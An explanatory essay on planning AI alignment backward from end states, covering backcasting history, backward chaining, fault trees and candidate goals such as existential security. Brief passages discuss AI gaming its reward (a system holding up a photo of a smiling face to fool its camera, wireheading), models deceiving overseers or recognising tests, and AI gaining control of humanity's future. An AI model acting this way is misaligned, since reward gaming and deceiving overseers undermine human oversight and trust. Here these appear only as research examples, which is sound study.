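# Planning AI Alignment Backward from a Distant End State

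## What planning backward means and where it came from

Plans for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ in where they begin. One planner looks at the models in use today and asks what they need next: a better test for dishonest answers, perhaps, or a defence against a trick that users have just discovered. Another picks a year such as 2040, writes down what must be true by then if things are to have gone well, and works back from there to the jobs that somebody has to start now. (2040 is also the year in the title of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year plan for delaying superintelligence that came out in July 2026.)

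Backward planning means choosing present actions by starting from a future condition, called the end state, and repeatedly asking what must be true beforehand for it to come about. Forward planning means choosing present actions based on current systems, trends and abilities, and revising the choice as these change.

Backward plans for AI mostly concern systems more capable than today's, such as transformative AI and superintelligence. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good, even when the system is more capable than they are. An end state might be a world in which superintelligence exists and is aligned, or one in which nobody has built it and governments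 can still stop anyone who tries.

An end state can serve as a boundary condition in the mathematical sense. The equation for a hanging rope describes how the rope curves at each point, and many curves satisfy it. If the rope has a known length and its ends are tied to two posts, only one curve remains. The posts are the boundary conditions. In planning, one boundary condition is the present, which nobody can choose, and the other is the end state, which every acceptable path must reach. Unlike with the rope, fixing both ends usually leaves many possible paths, so the end state rules out some paths but doesn't determine which of the rest to take.

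*Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making* (Geurs and van Wee, 2004) describes a study that worked under a constraint of this kind. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wanted to know what transport would look like if it stopped endangering health and ecosystems. The Dutch part of the study therefore required carbon dioxide emissions from transport in 2030 to be 80 per cent below their 1990 level, and set similar limits for other pollutants. The researchers set these limits using environmental criteria alone and looked at social and economic effects afterwards. They contrasted their 80 per cent cut with the Kyoto target of 6 per cent over about twenty years, a compromise between environmental and economic consequences. Any mixture of cleaner engines, fewer trips and moving freight from road to rail was acceptable if it met the limits.

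### Backcasting, from Lovins to Robinson

The Dutch researchers called their method backcasting. The term comes from futures studies, the field that examines how the future may or should turn out. Backcasting means describing a desired future and working back to the policies that would connect it with the present. The novelist Karl Schroeder, who has run backcasting sessions at conferences, gives an everyday example in *Backcasting*. Someone who wants to be a rock star in ten years first describes that future carefully, including how it differs from the present. She then asks what she would have to be doing a year before the breakthrough, where, and with whom. Next she asks what would make that earlier moment possible, and continues in small steps until she reaches the present.

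People aimed at distant targets long before the word "backcasting" existed. In 1967 Erich Jantsch recommended "normative forecasting" for setting goals in technology, on the model of the Apollo space programme. *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) traces backcasting itself to a dispute about energy. Energy forecasters of the 1970s extended past trends, predicted rapidly rising consumption, and looked mainly to large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to supply it. In 1976 Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, assumed instead that future demand depends mainly on the policies governments choose now. If so, anyone who forecasts demand in order to advise on policy has already assumed the policy. Lovins proposed a "backwards-looking analysis", which meant describing one or more desirable futures and working out which measures would steer the energy industry towards each. He and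 his followers examined futures called soft energy paths, in which societies need little energy and develop renewable sources to provide it.

The name "backcasting" dates from 1982. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, attribute it to John B. Robinson, who worked in Canada and credited Lovins with the underlying idea. In *Energy backcasting* (1982), Robinson proposed that analysts set policy goals and then determine how a country could meet them. He also turned Lovins's principles into a sequence of steps. According to Quist, the central step was to build a model of the economy in its final state and then a scenario of energy demand to match it. (A scenario is a connected account of one way events could unfold.) Demand then follows from the kind of economy people have chosen to aim for, whereas forecasters had projected it from a growth curve.

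Robinson wanted backcasts to indicate the relative feasibility of different energy futures and their social, environmental and political implications. He insisted that they were not blueprints. An analyst could therefore run several backcasts from competing goals and compare them before anyone committed to one.

Eight years later, in *Futures under glass: a recipe for people who hate to predict* (1990), Robinson proposed using the method for changes 20 to 100 years ahead, and for national problems of environment and development as well as energy. By then he also allowed for starting from a future that nobody wants and working backward to find ways to avoid it.

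### Robinson's steps

The 1990 version has six steps. Quist lists them, and Geurs and van Wee explain what the analyst does at each.

1. Determine the objectives. The analyst states the purpose of the study, its time span, its geographical reach and its subject, and decides how many scenarios to build.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. Wherever possible, a general aim becomes a number, so that there is something to measure the scenario against later.
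3. Describe the present system: what it produces and consumes, what materials flow through it, and what drives its development.
4. Specify the exogenous variables. These are the matters that the study takes as given from outside, such as population, economic growth and the price of fuel.
5. Construct the scenario. The analyst works out the end point and some points in between, and repeats the work until the parts are consistent with one another.
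6. Analyse the impacts. The analyst assesses the social, economic and environmental consequences, compares them with the goals of step 2, and returns to earlier steps where they do not fit.

Geurs and van Wee added a step before the impact analysis, in which planners work out what the scenario would require of people and institutions and which policies could bring that about. They also thought that Robinson's outline, like most backcasting studies, paid too little attention to the timing of events between the base year and the target year. Replacing every road vehicle, train, ship and aircraft takes at least 15 to 30 years, and planners have to decide on land use and infrastructure long before those decisions have a noticeable effect. A measure that must be complete in 2030 may therefore need a decision decades earlier, and planners can use such dates to connect a distant target with this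 year's decisions.

The energy plan that Damsø and colleagues drew up for Zealand, a Danish region of 17 municipalities, is a numerical example of planning backward. Their end state was a region that in 2050 runs entirely on renewable energy from its own territory. They then mapped the system as it stood in 2008, when demand was 96 petajoules (a petajoule is a million billion joules) and oil was the largest single source. Left unchecked, demand would reach 187 petajoules by 2050, while the region's renewable resources could yield about 129, so wind turbines and biogas plants alone could not close the gap. Thorough savings and efficiency measures, however, could bring demand down to 75 petajoules, which leaves some room for losses when energy is converted from one form to another. The savings are thus a precondition, something that must hold before a given step of the plan can succeed, and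 a planner who began with the turbines might not have noticed this for years.

The team then designed the energy system of 2050 in detail. They started with the sources that have an obvious use, such as wind power for electricity, went on to those whose treatment they took as given, such as manure for biogas, and left the flexible ones, such as crops for bioenergy, until last. In most versions of backcasting, the objective comes before the description of the present, and Damsø and colleagues kept to that order. But they judged it hard to say exactly what a future system will supply and consume without knowing the current one, so they set the goal first and filled in the end state after studying the present.

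### Likely, possible and desired futures

Forecasting and backcasting are easy to confuse when one study uses both, as the Zealand plan does. Its figure of 187 petajoules is a forecast. Damsø and colleagues distinguish the main kinds of futures study by the question the researcher asks. A forecaster asks what *will* happen, a writer of exploratory scenarios asks what *can* happen, and a backcaster asks how people can reach a certain target, and so what would have to happen on the way.

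Forecasters start with a system's initial conditions and a model of its causes, or simply with a trend, and calculate the likely result. According to Geurs and van Wee, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed exploratory scenarios in the 1950s to study how nuclear wars could start, and the oil company Shell later made them popular in business. Shell's planners wanted to plan without predicting what everyone regarded as unpredictable. They kept the elements of the future that they considered predetermined the same in every scenario and varied the ones they considered open. This gave them a set of different futures, none of which they had to believe in or want.

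Unlike both, a backcast is normative. The analyst chooses a future because it is desirable, regardless of how probable it is. That future must still be attainable, so Robinson's analyst checks whether the scenario is physically, technically and economically feasible, and forecasts help with that check. Two Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, argued in 2000 that the approaches complement each other, and Quist describes how they combined them. They compared the desired future with the best available forecasts and turned to backcasting if the forecasts made that future look unlikely. They then returned to ordinary forecasting models to quantify the measures the backcast had suggested.

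Another Swede, Karl Dreborg, set out the standard conditions for using backcasting in "Essence of backcasting" (1996), and Quist reports them. Backcasting suits problems that are complex and persistent and that call for major change. Dominant trends should be part of the problem, since extending them would also extend the problem. The problem should involve externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction and that markets do not deal with satisfactorily. The time horizon has to be long enough for people to develop radical alternatives.

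Dutch road traffic met these conditions fairly well. Geurs and van Wee record that car traffic grew by about a quarter between 1990 and 2000, despite policies meant to restrain it. Carbon dioxide emissions from transport rose by about 30 per cent in the same decade, although the government had aimed for no growth by 2000. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1990 could have predicted both increases correctly, but would have had little to offer a minister who wanted a different outcome.

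Dreborg also favoured starting from the end state because he thought that people's sense of what is possible or reasonable can be a major obstacle to change, and that images of the future should widen the range of solutions they are willing to consider. He therefore placed backcasting in what philosophers of science call the context of discovery, where people come upon ideas, and forecasting in the context of justification, where they show that ideas hold. He also gave human intentions a larger role in backcasting, which leaves room for people to decide to act differently, whereas forecasters model behaviour as the effect of causes.

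From the early 1990s, more of the people affected helped envision the future. The Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme, which ran from 1993 to 2001, brought companies, researchers and public interest groups together to ask how society could meet needs such as food in about 2040 with one twentieth of the environmental burden. The participants had to produce a research agenda and agree on who would carry it out. Philip Vergragt, who helped to shape the programme, and Van der Wel wrote that backcasting required an operational plan for the present as well as a vision. They defined the method as the "extrapolation of desired or inevitable futures back into the present". The Natural Step, a Swedish approach, brought backcasting to companies such as Ikea, where employees drew up the vision of a sustainable firm.

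### Backchaining and theories of change

Writing on AI took up the same idea under other names, one of them from computer science. Quist compared four approaches to backcasting and found that only two had a separate step for looking back, and that neither specified methods or tools for it. Computer scientists have a procedure for a similar step, called backward chaining, which goes from a goal to its preconditions and then to the preconditions of those. AI safety researchers shortened the term to "backchaining" and used it for their own decisions, such as which problem to work on or which skill to learn. Suppose a researcher wants a world in which no AI system deceives its overseers about anything important. She reasons that overseers must be able to detect deception, and that they might therefore need instruments that show what goes on inside a model, or tests that the model cannot recognise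 as tests. She continues until she reaches an experiment she could begin this month.

The other name, "theory of change", comes from people who design and evaluate social programmes. It is an account of how an activity is supposed to produce a result, with each intermediate step and the assumptions behind it written out. The arts and research network FoAM lists it next to backcasting in *Retrocasting*, a collection of techniques for working back from a proposed future to the present. In AI safety, a funder may ask a research group for its theory of change, expecting an explanation of how the group's papers would affect what AI developers or governments do.

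A theory of change can also be written forward. A group that already has a project can argue step by step from the project to the outcome it hopes for, and the document may look the same as one that began with the outcome. The group has planned backward only if it chose the outcome first and took up the project because the outcome required it.

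## How a backward plan is built and checked

In *Theory of Change* (2010), the American programmer and activist Aaron Swartz called planning forward from what one already knows how to do a "theory of action", and planning backward from the goal a "theory of change". If the goal is a smaller defence budget, a forward planner with a blog writes a post about defence spending, while a professional writer might write a book and an academic some papers. A backward planner starts from the smaller budget and asks how, concretely, to achieve it, then asks the same question about the answer.

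Swartz worked through the example with an audience. The defence budget shrinks if Congress passes a budget with a smaller authorisation for defence. That requires majorities in the House and Senate to vote for it and the president to sign it, so the planner needs to know what moves politicians. Swartz suggested their own view of what is right, their wish for re-election, and peer pressure or similar psychological motives, and he pursued the first. If a stranger met Nancy Pelosi in a hallway and explained why a cut would serve her beliefs, Pelosi would only smile and nod, because she would have no reason to trust the stranger. The planner therefore has to find out which people politicians do trust and what would persuade those people. Swartz stopped there, several steps short of anything his audience could do, and admitted that reaching a concrete action could take a while.

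### The steps

Written out in full, the procedure is as follows.

1. State the end state precisely enough that people could agree on whether it had come about. "A smaller defence budget than this year's" is precise enough, and "a more peaceful country" isn't.
2. List its immediate preconditions.
3. Mark which preconditions the plan needs jointly and which are alternatives. A budget cut needs the House and the Senate jointly. Persuading politicians and organising voters in their districts are alternatives, because either might deliver the votes.
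4. Do the same for each precondition, then for the preconditions of those.
5. End a branch on reaching an action that somebody can take now.
6. Run the chain forward from that action, asking at each link whether everything so far would really bring about the next thing.

The result is usually a tree, with preconditions marked as joint or alternative. The planner must secure every precondition in a joint set but only one in a set of alternatives. She can easily mark a precondition wrongly. For example, she might treat the president's signature as indispensable to passing a law, forgetting that two thirds of both chambers of Congress can override a veto.

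The forward run is needed because working backward mostly identifies necessary steps, which may not be enough together. Swartz noticed that once politicians agree the budget should shrink, someone still has to draft a measure, get it introduced, and get them to vote for that specific measure. None of these steps came up while he was asking what persuades politicians.

The same check applies to work on AI. Suppose a researcher at an AI company tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her goal is fewer dangerous releases. Working backward, she finds that managers must hold dangerous models back, and that to do so they need a test result they believe. She then checks the plan forward by assuming that her test has found a danger and asking what the managers would do. If they would release the model anyway, a better test won't reduce dangerous releases by informing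 their decision, and she should look at what would change that decision.

Some branches never reach an action the planner can take. Swartz's other example was making his own book a bestseller. Many people have to buy it, so he has to persuade them that they want it. To do that, the book has to meet some need and he has to explain how it does, and so on back to things he could do. One of his readers, Seth Finkelstein, replied that the chain might just as well end in "nobody knows how to do it", or in something very risky to attempt. The objection is fair, but finding a dead end on paper is also useful, because the planner can try another branch before spending any money on the first.

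### Backward chaining and backward induction

Backward chaining and backward induction are different methods, though people sometimes use the names interchangeably. Backward chaining starts from a single desired end state. Backward induction, which comes from game theory and economics, means solving a decision problem by first valuing every possible final state, good or bad, and then choosing the best action at each earlier stage.

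A two-stage decision with invented numbers shows the difference. A government can fund one of two research programmes this year. One would develop tools for inspecting data centres, so that countries could check one another's compliance with a treaty limiting AI. These tools have a 40 per cent chance of working. The other programme would build defences against attacks that use AI. Ten years later, the government decides whether to sign the treaty. The table gives the value of each final state on a scale from 0 to 100.

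| Programme funded now | Result | Value if it later signs | Value if it does not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection tools | Tools work (40%) | 100 | 30 |
| Inspection tools | Tools fail (60%) | 20 | 30 |
| Defences | Defences work | 25 | 65 |

The calculation starts with the later decision. If the inspection tools work, the government should sign, since 100 is more than 30. If they fail, it should stay out and get 30. If it has funded defences instead, it should stay out and get 65. For the earlier decision, funding inspection tools is therefore worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58, and funding defences is worth 65, so the government should fund the defences.

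Someone planning backward might well have picked the state worth 100 as her end state. A treaty that countries can check requires inspection tools, so she would have funded those. The two programmes are equally valuable if the tools have a 50 per cent chance of working, so her choice would have been right if their chance was higher. But she could have built her whole plan without finding out what the defences were worth.

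Backward induction also requires the planner to predict what people will choose later. The *Decision Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens. He would most like to hear them without being tied up and then continue home to Ithaca. A naive Ulysses assumes he can do this and sets off. A sophisticated Ulysses works backward from the island. He predicts that once he hears the song he will want to stay for ever, so he rules out that plan and has himself tied to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. Similarly, if the successors of the government in the example would dislike treaties enough to refuse to sign one even with working tools, the inspection programme is worth only 30.

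Some philosophers defend "resolute" choice instead, in which an agent sticks to the strategy she first judged best. The encyclopedia entry questions whether it makes sense to tell people to act against their preferences at the time. The difficulty is greater for a plan that runs for decades, because many of the people who choose later will not have made the plan.

Despite this advantage of backward induction, people settle for backward chaining because backward induction requires a known set of moves, every final state they can lead to, and a value for each state. Chess programs have all of this for endings with only a few pieces, but nobody has it for the development of AI up to 2040. A backward chainer only has to describe one end state and what would have to precede it, but she loses the comparison with other end states. She can recover part of that comparison by following Robinson's practice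 of running several backcasts from competing goals.

### Probabilities along a chain

A plan can consist entirely of likely steps and still be unlikely to work. If a plan needs five independent preconditions to hold, and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. For the whole plan to have an 80 per cent chance, each precondition would need a chance of about 96 per cent.

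Adding a second route, independent of the first and just as long, improves the odds considerably. Each route fails about 67 per cent of the time and both fail about 45 per cent of the time, so at least one succeeds about 55 per cent of the time. Making one of a single route's five preconditions certain helps less, raising its chance of success from 33 to 41 per cent, and making two certain raises it to 51 per cent.

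A backup for each precondition makes a plan more reliable than a second complete route does. If each of the five preconditions can be met in two independent ways, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, then each precondition has a 96 per cent chance of being met, and all five together have an 82 per cent chance. The planner pursues ten things in both cases, but with two separate routes the plan fails if one step fails on each, whereas with backups it fails only if both ways of meeting the same precondition fail. Backups work only where the parts are interchangeable. A vote won by persuasion counts the same as one won by pressure from constituents, but a method for inspecting one design of AI system may be useless on another.

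All these figures assume that the preconditions are independent, but they are often correlated. If the five hold or fail together because they all depend on one underlying fact, the plan succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If they compete, perhaps for the same staff or money, its chance of success can fall below 33 per cent, and to zero in the extreme case where exactly one of the five always fails.

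Having alternative routes helps much less if they tend to fail together. If the two routes above share one precondition, the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 55 per cent to 52. If they share four, it drops to 39 per cent, hardly better than a single route. Two plans for governing AI may look quite different but both fail if the United States and China stop talking to each other.

When a plan needs several preconditions to hold together, a planner can avoid assuming they are independent by estimating the probability of each one given the earlier ones. She estimates how likely the House is to pass the cut, how likely the Senate is to pass it if the House has, and how likely the president is to sign it if both have. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance that all the preconditions hold.

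It does not help with a precondition that nobody has listed. Suppose everyone has overlooked a sixth precondition of the five-step plan, one with a 50 per cent chance of being met. The plan then succeeds about 16 per cent of the time, half as often as its makers believe. Leaving out a necessary precondition always makes a plan look more likely to succeed than it is, while leaving out an alternative route makes it look less likely.

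Decision theorists call this problem unawareness. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes people who have no idea that their list might have gaps from people who suspect that it does. People who suspect a gap can allow for it, and the entry mentions two proposals for doing so. Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest judging from past occasions when a person discovered something she had not considered. Chloé de Canson argues that an agent should always give some probability to having missed something relevant. In practice, a planner might look back at ten earlier plans, count how many failed because of something that wasn't on their lists, and lower her current estimate accordingly.

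### Searching from one end or from both

A planner has to find a route before she can estimate its odds. Suppose that today and the end state are six steps apart and that there are ten options at every step. A search from one end covers 10⁶, or a million, paths. If she searches from both ends, each search has to go only three steps before they meet, which makes 10³ + 10³, or two thousand, paths. David Poole and Alan Mackworth give the general formula in the *More Sophisticated Search* section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. With *b* options at each step and *k* steps, a one-way search takes time proportional to *bᵏ*, and a symmetric two-way search takes time proportional to 2*b*ᵏᐟ². A human planner discards most of the million paths by instinct instead of listing them, so she is probably relying heavily on that instinct.

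The saving depends on the two searches meeting. Poole and Mackworth warn that two depth-first searches, which each follow one line as far as it goes before trying another, will probably pass each other by. Breadth-first searches, which extend every line one step at a time, are sure to meet if a path exists. They use more memory, though, and the University of Texas at Austin's *Forward vs. Backward Search* notes mention that a two-way search may need a lot of storage.

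Political campaigns often plan their first and last steps but leave the same gap between them. In *A Theory of Change* (2008), Swartz complained about groups that know a few steps at the beginning, such as writing to a newspaper or a congressman, and a few at the end, such as switching to alternative energy and preventing global warming. In between, he wrote, they seem to expect "some kind of miracle".

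Searching only from the goal is sometimes more efficient. Poole and Mackworth generally advise searching in the direction with fewer options at each step. According to the Texas notes, this favours working backward in many AI problems, because starting from the goal settles many details at once. If each state in the example had only three possible predecessors, a backward search would meet 3⁶, or 729, paths. However, the searcher must be able to generate the set of goal states and identify which states could lead directly to any given state. Computer scientists can often do that for a puzzle. A planner who asks what could lead directly to "AI has gone well" may find more possible predecessors than she can list, in which case searching backward saves no work.

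Knowing a place that the path has to pass through shortens the search in either direction. Poole and Mackworth call such places islands. Someone looking for the way between two rooms on different floors can look for a way to the lift, take it, and then look for a way from there to the other room. In the six-step example, one island halfway along cuts even a one-way search to two thousand paths, and two evenly spaced islands cut it to three hundred. A badly chosen island can lengthen the search or make the problem insoluble. A planner who insists that every good future runs through, say, a world AI agency by 2030 may find no path, even if a good future can be reached another way.

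### Starting from the disaster

A planner can also start from an outcome she wants to prevent and work back to its causes. Safety engineers do this with fault trees. They write an accident at the top, put its immediate causes underneath, mark whether the causes must occur together or any one is enough, and continue down to basic events such as a valve that sticks. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began using probabilistic risk assessment after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and the US nuclear regulator published its own fault tree handbook in 1981. An early calculation that gave a mission an unacceptably low chance of success discouraged NASA from such quantitative work until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

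People can reach an end state if one complete path to it holds, but to prevent a disaster they must block every path that leads to it. Breaking one link is enough to block a path. If there are ten independent paths to a disaster and people block each with 95 per cent reliability, the chance that they block all ten is only about 60 per cent.

Suppose a catastrophe can happen in two ways. Either a company trains an AI system with a harmful goal and deploys it widely, or thieves steal a system and use it in an attack. Preventing one step in each path is enough, such as the harmful goal and the theft, or the wide deployment and the attack. Preventing the harmful goal and the wide deployment is not enough, because thieves could still steal a system and attack with it. Engineers call a sufficient combination a path set. *Qualitative Analysis*, a page in PTC's software manual, defines a path set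 as a set of events whose non-occurrence guarantees that the accident does not happen.

If the lists were complete, the two ways of planning would give the same result, since each path set for the accident describes a way to prevent it. But real lists have gaps. A planner who overlooks a way to succeed can still use the ways she found, while a planner who overlooks a way to disaster leaves it unguarded.

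In *Defusing AGI Danger*, Mark Xu recommended the reversed form as an additional way to think about the safety of AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can do with their minds. In his example, a bomb is about to explode and a person has to make sure nobody gets hurt. Working back from that goal, she might decide to defuse the bomb, realise that she doesn't know how, and conclude that she should take a bomb disposal class, but there is no time. So she asks instead why the explosion would hurt anyone. A timer reaches zero, current flows from a battery into the explosive, the explosion throws out bits of metal, and the metal hits people because they are close and nothing is in the way. If that account is complete, breaking any link in it will keep people from getting hurt. She could move the people, put something solid in front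 of them, or disconnect the battery.

Xu objected that ordinary backchaining can leave a person fixated on one path when many exist. The problem there is skipping the alternatives, since a planner who had listed other ways to keep people from getting hurt would have thought of moving them. Still, he had a good reason to expect the disaster to prompt more ideas, because people find it easier to be specific about something they expect to happen than about a success they can't yet picture.

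Xu then tried the method on an argument by Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo argued that people will build AGI, that it will consist of autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that those goals will differ from what humans want, and that such systems will gain control of humanity's future. Xu thought economic incentives made it very hard to stop people from building AGI or deploying it widely, so he concentrated on the claims about goals. He arrived at six research questions, including how to keep an AI system's goals from growing large in scope and whether some simple goal would produce an aligned agent. AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other and a human judges, might answer both, because "win a debate" may be compatible with human values and stay small in scope.

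Xu thought the value of removing specific dangers depends on whether AI systems are safe by default. If they are safe unless something specific goes wrong, this approach is as sensible as looking for faults in an aircraft. If they are dangerous unless someone has a good reason to think otherwise, removing one danger is like checking ten lines of a thousand-line program for bugs, and he considered it more useful to work back from the desired outcome. He also warned that the story of the danger may be wrong. Someone who fears that a ghost in the machine will rewrite its own code may spend years on safeguards against that and leave the real danger untouched.

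In the essay's comments, readers argued about how to divide effort between the two approaches. One proposed a simple model in which each doubling of the hours spent on an approach adds the same amount of value. The best division of time is then in proportion to the probability that each approach is right, so someone who thinks working back from success is 80 per cent likely to be the right approach should give it 80 per cent of her time. If returns did not diminish at all, she should give it all her time.

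### Tracing a failure to the training process

One way to check a story about dangerous AI is to ask how the dangerous system would have come to exist. *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment* (Adam Shimi, 2020) describes a method for this, which Shimi learned from Evan Hubinger. Local search includes training methods such as gradient descent, which improve a model through many small changes that each lower a measure of error called the loss. The researcher starts from a supposed failure and looks for a way ordinary training could produce a system that fails like that.

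Shimi's example is a system that is supposed to maximise the time his friend Tom spends smiling, with a loss that depends on whether its camera sees Tom smile. The system could cheat by holding a picture of a smiling Tom in front of the camera. To see whether training would lead to this cheat, Shimi looked at the behaviours around it. Changing the cheat slightly would raise the loss sharply, so it is probably a local minimum, where small changes don't reduce the loss and training tends to remain. The honest alternatives are complicated, because making a real person smile all the time takes elaborate action. Shimi concluded that a large region of possible models leads to the cheat and that such failures should be frequent, which agrees with published lists of AI systems that have gamed their objectives.

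Shimi gave several reasons why the trace can also fail. The researcher may have missed a scenario. There may be no likely scenario, in which case the problem would arise only if developers switched to a completely different way of training AI. Or the method may not fit the problem, since it works only for specific behaviours of trained systems. It also relies on training methods staying broadly the same until AGI arrives. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, said he had learned from the technique that several of his concepts were confused, including wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. Neither he nor Shimi reported how often the method correctly predicts real failures.

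### What a backward planner has to assume

Every backward planner assumes she can describe the end state. The Zealand planners could, because they were counting petajoules. "Superintelligence exists and is aligned" is harder to describe, because people would also need a way to tell an aligned superintelligence from one that only appears aligned. Without knowing how the two would differ, a planner can't list what must come before the end state.

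The planner also assumes she knows what causes what. Swartz's audience could draw on decades of experience with Congress, and could have asked a former staff member whether the chain was realistic. Planners who work back from a world with superintelligence have no such experience for the later links, and critics of backward planning object that such long chains mislead. Some theories of change don't have a full chain behind them. In the comments on *why a theory of change is better than a theory of action*, a reader pointed out that WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, had no multi-step plan. It believed that one particular mechanism could produce large changes, and a plan like that depends heavily on that one belief.

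Her list of routes must also be fairly complete, though it will never be entirely so. Gaps matter more when she is trying to prevent a disaster, because she then needs every route that is at all likely. If she is working toward success, she can manage with a short list as long as one route on it is good.

Finally, every link needs somebody able to act, which planners easily forget when they write steps such as "governments agree on a limit". Bridgespan's *Theory of Change* (2016), written for philanthropists by a consultancy that advises charities, tells planners to name the key players, including themselves, and to explain what each must do and why each is likely to do it. For a treaty on AI, the planner would have to identify the governments, the officials who would negotiate, what each country would gain by signing, and someone who can start the process this year.

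## What can serve as the end state

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, noticed that researchers who gave "safe AI" as their long-term goal often meant different things by it. He suggested asking them for their success stories, meaning scenarios in which their work contributes to a good outcome, and described five he had heard.

The most ambitious story is the sovereign singleton, an autonomous superhuman AI that takes over the world and optimises it according to some specification of human values. A pivotal tool is an AI that people use for one decisive act, after which it stops and waits for instructions. A corrigible contender, meaning one that lets people correct it, has no long-term aims of its own. It pursues what its users currently want and competes with other AIs on their behalf. In the story of the interim quality-of-life improver, world powers have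 agreed to limit AI, so researchers can take their time while modest, fairly safe systems cure diseases. A research assistant helps a leading AI project widen its lead. Dai rated each story by what it would require.

| Success story | Autonomy of the AI | Difficulty of the safety problems | Reliance on people being safe | Lead needed over other AIs | Assumes strong global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
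| Sovereign singleton | High | Very high | Low | High | No |
| Pivotal tool | Low | Medium | High | High | No |
| Corrigible contender | Medium | High | High | None | No |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | Low | Low | Medium | None | Yes |
| Research assistant | Low | Low | Medium | Low | No |

The ratings are guesses, and Dai invited readers to dispute them, but they show that an AI can be easier to make safe and yet depend more on whoever uses it. Only the singleton and perhaps the contender describe a condition that could last, while the others are stages leading to something else. A planner can work back from a stage, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has done, but she still needs some idea of what should follow it.

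Four questions help compare proposed end states: whether anyone could tell that the world had reached one, whether it would last, whether the world could get there from its present state, and whether people with different values could accept it.

### Existential security

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have achieved. Existential security is a state in which that risk is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argues that existential security should be the central goal of AI governance. The group uses the term "theory of victory" for this goal combined with a plausible strategy for reaching it.

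The argument for such a strict standard is that small annual risks accumulate. If the risk of an existential catastrophe stays at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Convergence Analysis concludes that any risk above a negligible level makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. That follows only if the risk never falls towards zero. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, humanity would have an 82 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. A planner could therefore aim for a risk that keeps falling, even if it is not yet tiny.

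Convergence Analysis wants the expected time to failure to be several hundred or several thousand years, which nobody can measure directly. A long period without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without one. Convergence Analysis doesn't count nuclear deterrence as existential security, because it works only while the leaders of nuclear powers behave more or less rationally. The same reasoning applies to AI. To judge whether the world is secure, people would have to look at what keeps the risk low and what failures would raise it.

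Existential security lasts by definition, so the hard part is reaching it. For centuries, somebody must be able to notice dangerous AI development and either stop it or defend against it. Convergence Analysis discusses three ways to do this and doesn't choose between them. Planning for this end state means working on monitoring, enforcement and defence now.

Existential security is also the end state that people with different values could most easily share, since nearly everyone objects to extinction. They would disagree about how much to sacrifice for it. A person with an incurable disease may not want to wait several decades for the medicine that more advanced AI could discover, and a country that is behind in AI may not want a treaty that keeps it behind. Existential security also doesn't determine what people do once they are safe, and Convergence Analysis regards it as a way to keep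 their options open.

### A long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two philosophers associated with Oxford, have proposed using that safety for a long reflection. MacAskill describes it in *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence. During the long reflection, the world is stable and safe from calamity, and people debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. They postpone irreversible choices, such as how to divide up other star systems, until the debate has made progress.

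One of Dai's readers pointed out that his interim quality-of-life improver resembles this. Dai credited the story to Rohin Shah, who replied that it is unclear how much global coordination it needs. The world may not need much if helpful, limited AI can compete with riskier systems, but it needs a great deal if dangerous AI turns out to be very easy to build.

Whether to wait depends on what people would learn and what they would risk meanwhile. Suppose that settling everything now would produce a future worth 10 per cent of the best one humanity could achieve, and that a century of debate would raise this to 20 per cent. The debate is then worth the wait if humanity has a better than even chance of reaching the end of the century with its options still open. If the debate would not improve the outcome, waiting is not worth any risk.

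*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals, points out that making existential risk negligible may require people to decide how to govern the world, whether to settle space and how far to deploy AI. They would then be settling some of the questions that the reflection was supposed to consider first. Defenders can answer that some decisions are easier to reverse than others, and that a treaty banning a technology for thirty years is a smaller commitment than building it. That seems right for some cases, but a world authority strong enough to enforce such a ban for centuries would be hard to dissolve.

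People could tell when a long reflection had begun, since they would have agreed to postpone certain acts, but they would find it much harder to tell when it should end. The survey suggests that this might take godlike oversight, or institutions that nobody knows how to build. Stability is also doubtful, because a country or company that stopped waiting and claimed the solar system's resources could outgrow all the others. The proposal has broad appeal, since people who disagree about ethics can agree to postpone irreversible choices. It appeals less to those who believe, perhaps on religious grounds, that humanity already has the answer.

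### Superintelligence aligned with human values

A different response is to let a superintelligence carry out human values, or work out what they are. *What Success Might Look Like*, a sketch of a world with many superintelligences, distinguishes three kinds of target people could give an AI. With a static target, they write down the values once and the AI follows them forever. With a semi-static target, they specify a procedure for the AI to work out what to pursue. With a dynamic target, people stay involved and can always change the AI's goals.

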